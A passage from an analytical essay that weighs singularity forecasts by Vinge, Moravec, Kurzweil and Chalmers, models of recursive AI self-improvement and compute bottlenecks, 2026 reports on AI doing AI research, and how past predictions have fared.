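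His favourite example of such pessimism is the Human Genome Project. In the 2005 book he recalls that in 1990 biochemists had needed a year to transcribe one ten-thousandth of the genome, so they expected the rest to take a century or more. If the amount transcribed doubles every year, the total passes 100% in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. But transcribing a genome means repeating one well-defined operation about three billion times. Biochemists knew in 1990 what a finished genome would look like and what fraction they had, whereas nobody has an equivalent measure for understanding the brain. The example shows that brain scanning might speed up in this way, but Allen and Greaves worried mostly about what would come after the scanning.

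The genome argument is stronger, and it counts against the idea that every circuit has its own separate design. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. The genome works only inside a living cell, and building a brain from it depends heavily on the chemistry of the cell and the growing embryo. A researcher who has the genome but doesn't understand that process is like someone with a short computer program in an unknown language. So Kurzweil put a limit on how much design information there is to discover, but he didn't show how long it would take to discover it.

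Neither side of the dispute focused on the method that produced modern AI. Developers use a fairly short program to train neural networks on an enormous amount of text and other data, and the networks gain abilities that nobody designed in detail. Developers still don't fully understand how the networks produce their answers. This weakens the complexity brake considerably, because Allen and Greaves assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before building it. Their argument still applies to the brain itself, and perhaps to any problem that training on data can't solve, but it no longer gives a strong reason to put human-level AI beyond 2045.

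Kurzweil deserves some credit for foreseeing this approach. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that people would train large neural networks to understand language, then have them read "all of the world's literature", and he expected computers to be reading with understanding during the 2010s. He also distinguished a compact initial design from the much larger amount learned from experience, which describes a trained network rather well. But he called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" and based his software timetable on it. In the 2024 book, he says that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. That is true only loosely, because the networks borrow the general idea of connected neurons, but their developers did not build them by scanning a brain and copying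 its regions.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will therefore support Kurzweil's date and his confidence in cheaper computing, but not his account of where the software would come from. Whether $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing also matters less than he supposed, because developers can train a system on hardware costing far more than that and then copy it. Like Moravec, he knew that trained systems could be copied. His company had spent years teaching one research computer to recognise speech, and any customer could then download the result in seconds.

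## Would intelligent machines improve themselves at a runaway rate?

Kurzweil mostly expected machine researchers to continue the existing trend in progress, whereas Good and Vinge expected them to speed progress up far beyond it. Hardware trends can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what happens after machines take over the research. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out, premise by premise, the case for runaway improvement. Economists have since expressed its main assumption as a number they can try to estimate.

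### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
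3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step of Chalmers's argument carries the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate efforts to prevent them. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so he defended a much slower singularity than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

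He relies on two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on whether people can extend the method they used to build the first AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't get cleverer children by reproducing more skilfully. Copying a brain more accurately wouldn't produce a cleverer one either, though Chalmers thought copies might help researchers find a better method. Machine learning, the method developers now use, is easier to extend because they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

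Chalmers rewrites Good's argument for the move from AI+ to AI++ as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some margin, so it can design a better machine than they could. It therefore builds a successor more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin, and the successor does the same. After enough generations, the result is AI++.

Most of this argument is definition and logic. Its main substantive claim is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the argument's "most crucial assumption" and the most promising place to attack it. In 2012 he said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his article focused on the thesis.

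If every machine builds one that is 10% more intelligent, the 49th generation is over a hundred times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers also considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continues forever, its gains total only about 21%.

Chalmers thought proportionality plausible because small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is weak evidence for proportionality because nobody knows how much more intelligent Turing was than average, and because he built on other mathematicians' work.

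The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and a correlation between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If the correlation is weak, machines could become far better at programming without becoming much better at anything else. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously, but thinks a singularity is more likely not to happen because people or machines choose not to build the next generation.

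### A model with a clock

Chalmers's induction says nothing about how long each generation takes. He adds "soon after" on the grounds that the machines will run much faster than brains, which is Vinge's point about speed again. A simple growth model gives a better answer. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that machines do all the research on improving them. The model makes two assumptions:

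- Research effort rises in step with capability. If *A* doubles, the machines do twice as much research per month, and nothing is lost through duplicated work.
- The returns to research are *r*, so each doubling of all the research ever done produces *r* doublings of *A*.

To double their capability, the machines must multiply the total stock of research by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the machines are also twice as capable as they were, so they do the same amount of research in half the time. Each doubling thus takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

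The threshold is *r* = 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research, *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | When capability becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | Never |
| 1 | As long | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Never |
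| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | After about 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | After about 41 months |

Faster computers would shorten each successive doubling by the same factor but would not change the threshold. So Vinge's appeal to machine speed can explain why change would start quickly, but not why it would keep speeding up.

Chalmers's induction proves little about timing, as the row for *r* = 0.5 shows. Every machine in that row can eventually design one twice as good, so the series never ends, but seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, take 127 years. Someone could accept that machines will always be able to improve on themselves and still reject an intelligence explosion.

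### What the model leaves out

Even with *r* above 1, progress must eventually slow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think the limits are far off. They estimate very roughly that training a language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses by adulthood. Matching the brain would take almost 17 doublings of efficiency, and they don't regard the brain as the limit.

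The model also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers have to design and train a new system before it can help to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the generation time stays above some minimum, larger improvements in each generation can't make up for it.

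Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that meets Ord's condition. Suppose that computer speeds double after every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord points out that chipmakers can't keep shortening the time between generations of chips, so the real process would fall behind this curve long before the end.

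Growth is still fast without the infinity. With the values from the row for *r* = 2, if developers can replace their AI systems only once every three months, capability in month 42 is about 73 times its starting level. The original model has already reached infinity by then. By month 54, capability is about 370,000 times its starting level. Ord concludes that if self-improvement becomes explosive, we should expect growth of this kind, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

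This matters because writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Ord's argument makes the first kind very unlikely but does not count against the second.

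Ord also objects that many of these models aren't about intelligence. Economists often let *A* stand for efficiency, so that doubling it lets a company run twice as many copies of the same system. He calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But these models don't test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never do what one exceptional researcher can.

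### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rejects the assumption that growth would keep accelerating. He calls the hypothesis's growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" and argues that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom gives enough reason to accept them. One reason he gives is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ideas take more effort.

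The best-known evidence for this comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. In 2020 they reported that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

For chips, however, this evidence puts *r* at about 5. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, which is only 4.2 doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. Chip research became much harder, but each doubling of effort still brought about five doublings of components. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion requires only that the researchers improve at least as fast.

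Runaway improvement in chips still doesn't follow. Bloom and his co-authors measured research by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as people, and machines that replaced the people would not multiply the equipment. New chips also need factories that take years to build. This is why recent writers concentrate on software, where a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost as soon as it has one.

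In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the report's estimates imply that a fixed number of human researchers would not make software progress accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. With automation, the number of researchers grows as the software improves. Eth and Davidson also considered AI systems that shorten their successors' training, which would reduce Ord's generation time, though not to zero.

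Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published in each area. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which would put all three areas above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1.

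Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress would accelerate if machines did all the research and nothing else held it back. Their model lets the number of researchers and the difficulty of research vary separately:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is research effort, which they assume rises in proportion to *A*. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, and *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. Averaged over the three areas, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months.

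The value of *λ* is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because people duplicate each other's work. Ord takes 1 as the maximum for *λ*. If *λ* is 1 and *β* stays at 1.01, *r* falls to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears. But *λ* and *β* come from the same data, so it may be unfair to change only *λ*. Setting *λ* to 1 but keeping *r* at 1.39 still gives a tenfold acceleration, in about 23 months. The forecast therefore depends on which of these values the data support, and three small samples aren't enough to tell.

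The value is probably high partly because computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may count improvements that came from bigger computers as results of software research, which would make *r* too high. They also name errors that would make *r* too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools for it to use, and they assume that more capable systems are worth only proportionately more researchers.

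### Could machines do the research without more computers?

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments. If machines multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of computers, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

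Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as a question of how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is below 1, the useful research from a fixed set of computers has an upper limit, however many researchers there are. An explosion through software alone would then be possible only if human researchers could also have caused one without growing in number. If *σ* is above 1, there is no such limit.

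The table shows how much this matters under a standard formula in which researchers and computing start out equally important and the amount of computing stays fixed.

| Increase in researchers | Useful research effort if *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 1 | If *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | 2.00 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

With *σ* at 0.5, a million times as many researchers do only twice as much useful work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems take no more computing power to run than today's. In the left-hand column, the top and bottom of that range would give almost the same result.

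Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from how AI companies divided their resources as relative prices changed, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest training runs do. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments must grow, the limited data suggest a software explosion can't happen. Making the software more efficient wouldn't help, since it would reduce the compute needed for training runs and experiments in the same proportion.

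This bottleneck may not hold, because researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and better researchers may learn to predict more. But some of the best algorithms show their full value only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by about 1.5 a year for small systems and 2.5 a year for the largest. If this difference comes from the algorithms themselves, progress would slow when companies stopped adding computers. The difference may instead reflect only what companies chose to look for, since they expected larger computers every year.

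Training runs also limit the pace of improvement, since they can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Data may also run short, as Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, systems can produce their own data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Experiments in biology take longer and give less certain results, so machines might improve quickly at AI research while their knowledge of biology lagged behind.

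François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing reasoning tests, made a more general objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that no mind achieves much by itself, because what people can do depends on their bodies, tools, culture and surroundings. If one part of this system improves, he argued, another part limits it. His example of an existing system that improves itself was science. Scientists build better instruments and train more scientists, but he judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear even though the resources devoted to it had grown exponentially.

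The scientists in Chollet's example had better and better instruments, however, but people still had to do most of the thinking, and each generation started with much the same brains as the last. Chan and colleagues make a similar reply about technology in general. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing share of the work of building its successors, so each improvement would speed up more of the process. Chollet's objection is strongest where some of the work is hard to automate, so it applies more to drug trials or chip factories than to software research, which happens mostly inside computers.

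### How much AI research does AI do?

By 2026, AI companies were reporting that their own systems did a large part of this work. Most of the evidence comes from these companies, which have the best data but also benefit from appearing to be ahead.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Code output per person had risen eightfold, according to a company chart reproduced in DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*. These are striking changes in how programmers work, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

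Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring research. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed about 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in early 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic calculates this figure itself, and said in its September post on the index that its own models made the ratings.

Even if the 26% is accurate, its direct effect is modest. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, a project would finish 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. So the index could rise a long way before overall progress sped up much, and progress could then accelerate quickly as the last human tasks disappeared. The calculation leaves out any research that people would never have attempted without AI, so the real benefit may already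 be larger.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, judging by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report showing how much a typical OpenAI researcher spent on coding agents. Daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, then to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the final jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers found the agents worth using, but spending is an input to research and is weak evidence of what they discovered.

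Some evidence concerns judgement as well as programming. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model chose better research steps than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the conference itself. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

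### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to turn such reports into a test. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. This condition is weaker than infinite growth, but an explosion through software alone would require it.

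They follow the effect of an improvement around the loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, making the algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
2. More capable systems increase the amount of effective research.
3. More research produces better algorithms. The economists take the returns at this step to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have been tripling every year.

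They calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises effective research by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They compare this with progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent. Its models had gained 16 points by Opus 4.8. In a company survey, Anthropic's staff reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if the full gain were real, it would come to only 9% a point, and staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be about 4% a point.

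The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times a year that covers more of the development process. If that figure is right and research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to roughly 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it didn't disclose the starting share.

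In a note about the paper, researchers at METR (2026) call this calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

They also expect that any acceleration may be narrow at first. AI is improving fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of the work of making algorithms more efficient. AI could therefore improve its own algorithms quickly without gaining better judgement or a talent for choosing research problems. The process could also stall if its faster parts were held up by the parts that AI can't improve. This gives Chalmers's worry about correlation a plausible mechanism.

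Chan and colleagues are more worried. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but say that newer systems are probably approaching it and that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI will by mid-2028 complete research projects that take months. Their statement about the threshold cites Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The mix of authors is still notable because some of them run the research they are warning about.

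Forecasts vary partly because people are forecasting different events. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing, a measure that combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because machines might design their successors unaided while each generation still took longer than the last, as in the rows of the first table where *r* is below 1. Ord, interviewed by Wiblin in July 2026, thought that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

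The companies could narrow this disagreement considerably. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and comparing the results. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that extra researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, outsiders would have direct evidence of a bottleneck they have so far had to guess at.

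## How have the predictions fared so far?

Most of the important dates are still in the future. The table quotes each forecast directly where the wording is short enough. Kurzweil's 2005 wording is as quoted by AI Impacts, and the 2045 entry paraphrases what he told the *Guardian*, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.

| Forecast | Wording | What would count as success | Status in October 2026 |
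|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | By 2023, people know how to build a mind beyond the human level | Missed, on any ordinary reading |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | The first such mind appears between those years | Open, with four years left |
| Moravec, 2004 | 100 trillion operations a second in "a $1,000 personal computer-class machine by about 2030" | A household can buy that speed at that price | Roughly met, depending on which operations count |
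| Moravec, 1999 | Robots match people by 2040 and surpass them "well before 2050" | Robots can do whatever people can, and then more | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | "computers to pass the Turing test" by "the end of the 2020s" | A machine wins his bet with Mitch Kapor | Open, though machines have passed shorter tests |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | People will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045 | Unclear, since there is no agreed way to measure this | Open |

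It is fairer to count Vinge's thirty-year prediction as a miss and judge him on the window he gave to avoid ambiguity. He could have argued that he promised only "the technological means", and the language models of 2023 may yet turn out to be early versions of something superhuman. But nobody in 2023 could have said whether he was right in that sense, and his next sentence had the human era ending "shortly after".

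### Does $1,000 buy a brain yet?

Moravec's hardware forecast is the easiest to check, and it has held up well. The cheapest way for a household to get fast arithmetic is to buy a graphics card, a circuit board that draws video game images and also runs neural networks efficiently. In January 2025 Nvidia launched one, the GeForce RTX 5080, at $999. Each of its 10,752 arithmetic units can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, at about 2.6 billion cycles a second. That makes about 56 trillion operations a second, a little over half of Moravec's 100 trillion, though the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

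Moravec's prediction looks more accurate after adjusting for inflation. A thousand dollars in 1998 was equivalent to nearly $2,000 in 2025, and Nvidia's larger RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, does about 105 trillion operations a second, though shops often charged more. Even at those higher prices, Moravec was within a factor of two or three five years before his deadline, after the speed available to a household had risen about a hundred-thousandfold.

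These operations are not strictly comparable with Moravec's MIPS. He rated ordinary processors, which carry out varied instructions one after another and often branch depending on the results. A graphics card does the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. It reaches its advertised speed only if the program suits this and the memory can supply the numbers fast enough, a problem Moravec had already met on the Connection Machine. On a program with many branches, the card is much slower than 56 trillion operations a second suggests.

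The same figure may be too low for neural networks, which still work well when each number has only a few digits. Nvidia advertises about 1,800 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5080 at its lowest precision, 32 times the earlier figure. That is five doublings, or seven to ten years of progress at the usual rates, so the choice of operation changes the date as much as most of the arguments about the brain did.

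Kurzweil set a harder target and missed it. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $4,000, or roughly $6,000 after inflation, would perform 20,000 trillion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times less. The comparison is a little unfair, because graphics cards provided more computation per dollar. Cards that did about 13 trillion operations a second cost around $1,200, so $6,000 would have bought about 67 trillion. Kurzweil was still wrong by a factor of 300, which would take eleven years to make up at the 16-month doubling time he now uses.

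Now that robots can have as much computing power as a brain, we can also begin to apply Moravec's own test, which is whether such robots still lack particular animal or human skills. Robots remain far clumsier than people or monkeys at handling unfamiliar objects, but Moravec allowed about ten years for the software, so the comparison isn't fair yet.

### The signs Vinge said to watch for

One of the changes Vinge also expected people to notice as the singularity approached was the automation of "higher- and higher-level jobs". He thought existing tools, such as programs that solve equations symbolically and help engineers with drawings, had already released people from most low-level drudgery. Automation has clearly moved up to higher-level work since then, as Anthropic's figures for its own code and research suggest. But those figures cover tasks rather than the jobs Vinge wrote about,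 and people still direct the work.

He also expected that "the predictions of true technological unemployment" would "finally come true". In 1998 he added that the unemployment would have to be persistent, not just the result of jobs moving to new sectors. The evidence so far is mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported in 2025 that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American workforce over nearly the same period and found no discernible disruption.

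Both results can be correct, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The disagreement is mainly about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have taken on fewer beginners even without AI. The Stanford group tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. Vinge meant that jobs would be gone for good, which a few years of weak hiring can't show, even if AI caused it.

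Vinge's most interesting sign of whether the singularity was coming was how people build software. In 1998 he wrote that if engineers kept writing large systems in the traditional, deterministic way, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, his imaginary law under which faster hardware brings ever smaller percentage gains in software. If they turned to "biological" methods that give up exact predictability, the singularity was probably coming. He thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms, and he expected people to trust such systems with lives, as they had long trusted dogs.

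This was a very good forecast. Fifteen years from 1998 is 2013, and neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012. Developers train these systems instead of specifying their behaviour, usually allow some randomness in the output, and can't fully explain the results. Neural networks also help steer cars.

It is less clear whether the arrival of the biological methods counts against Murphy's Counterpoint. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that economists used to study self-improvement, capability rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. This is the logarithmic rule Vinge feared, in which each multiplication of the input by the same factor adds the same amount to the score. The index's scale is arbitrary, and a point near the top may represent far more progress than a point near the bottom, so this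 doesn't prove that progress must fizzle out. Still, the biological methods were supposed to escape this rule, and they haven't obviously done so.

Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not coming. Clock speeds did stall at about that time, but chipmakers put more processors on each chip and the price of computing kept falling, so hardware did not level off in the way that matters for his argument.

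### Marking Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil made far more predictions that can be checked. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, on subjects from clothing to warfare. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Counting both of these categories as successes, his success rate fell from 94% to 86% between the two counts. Luu, who has reviewed the records of many futurists, notes that people often repeat the 86% figure.

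Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, wanted an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, first rated ten of the predictions for 2009, chosen at random, and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one he couldn't classify. He then divided the chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people volunteered directly, one of whom rated every statement. Another group rated statements through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good deeds.

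In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated the whole list. He told them to ignore changes caused by Covid-19 and not to give extra credit for difficulty, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true (Armstrong 2020, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*). The 2019 percentages in the table come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

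| Who marked them | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% ("entirely" or "essentially" correct) | 12% ("partially" correct) | 2% |
| Nine direct volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Thirty-four volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

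Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions differ from everyone else's largely because of how he interprets their wording. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their shirts. That would satisfy hardly anyone who read the prediction in 1999 and took it literally. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. His assessment of telephones that translate speech seems fair: he says that none were on sale in June 2009 but that they were popular by December.

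Kurzweil answers that critics pick out his few mistakes, and that a prediction only a few years early is essentially correct because he organised the book by decades. A reader of Armstrong's post made a better point in Kurzweil's favour, that volunteers may not know how widespread a new technology has become. Nobody checked this by showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to mark the predictions again.

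These percentages also depend on how people divide up a text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on a prediction about intelligent roads that was wrong. Related predictions, such as several about the speeds of different computers, can also succeed or fail together. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and he called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The judgment that Kurzweil was an acceptable prognosticator is plausible but hard to confirm, because no other forecaster from 1999 has answered the same questions.

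The kinds of mistake Kurzweil made are more informative than the totals. The volunteers unanimously judged five of his predictions for 2019 false, all of them about virtual reality or remote touch. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes did not arrive either. The two predictions the volunteers rated most accurate were that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. Kurzweil also did much better on software, including speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks. This is a little awkward for him, because his theory deals much more with hardware than with software.

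Kurzweil also tended to confuse what technology would allow with what people would choose to do. He predicted that most meetings would take place online by 2019. They could have, but most did not, so the volunteers marked the prediction false. The pandemic made it true a year later. This kind of error should affect his 2029 date for human-level AI less than it affected his predictions about schools and offices, because the 2029 prediction is about what technology will be able to do.

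One reader suggested that Kurzweil gets the direction right but expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. If so, the thirty years he predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would take would become sixty, which gives 2059. Recent progress in language doesn't fit that pattern very well, because it fell behind his schedule for the 2010s and then caught up quickly.

### The bet with Kapor

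Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has one precise test. In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake, according to *Bet 1* (2002), is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules:

1. A committee of three chooses the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, each have a seat, and they agree on the third member.
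2. Three judges chat by text with three people and one computer, without knowing which is which. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.
4. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

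The rules set a minimum of three trials per session but not the number the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. If the computer imitated a person perfectly, the judges would be ranking the candidates at random and calling whichever they put last the machine. The computer would then pass a given trial only 56% of the time, because it has to finish level with or above two real people who are just as convincing. Its chance of success would be 92% if one pass in three trials were enough, but 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee would have to settle how many passes are required.

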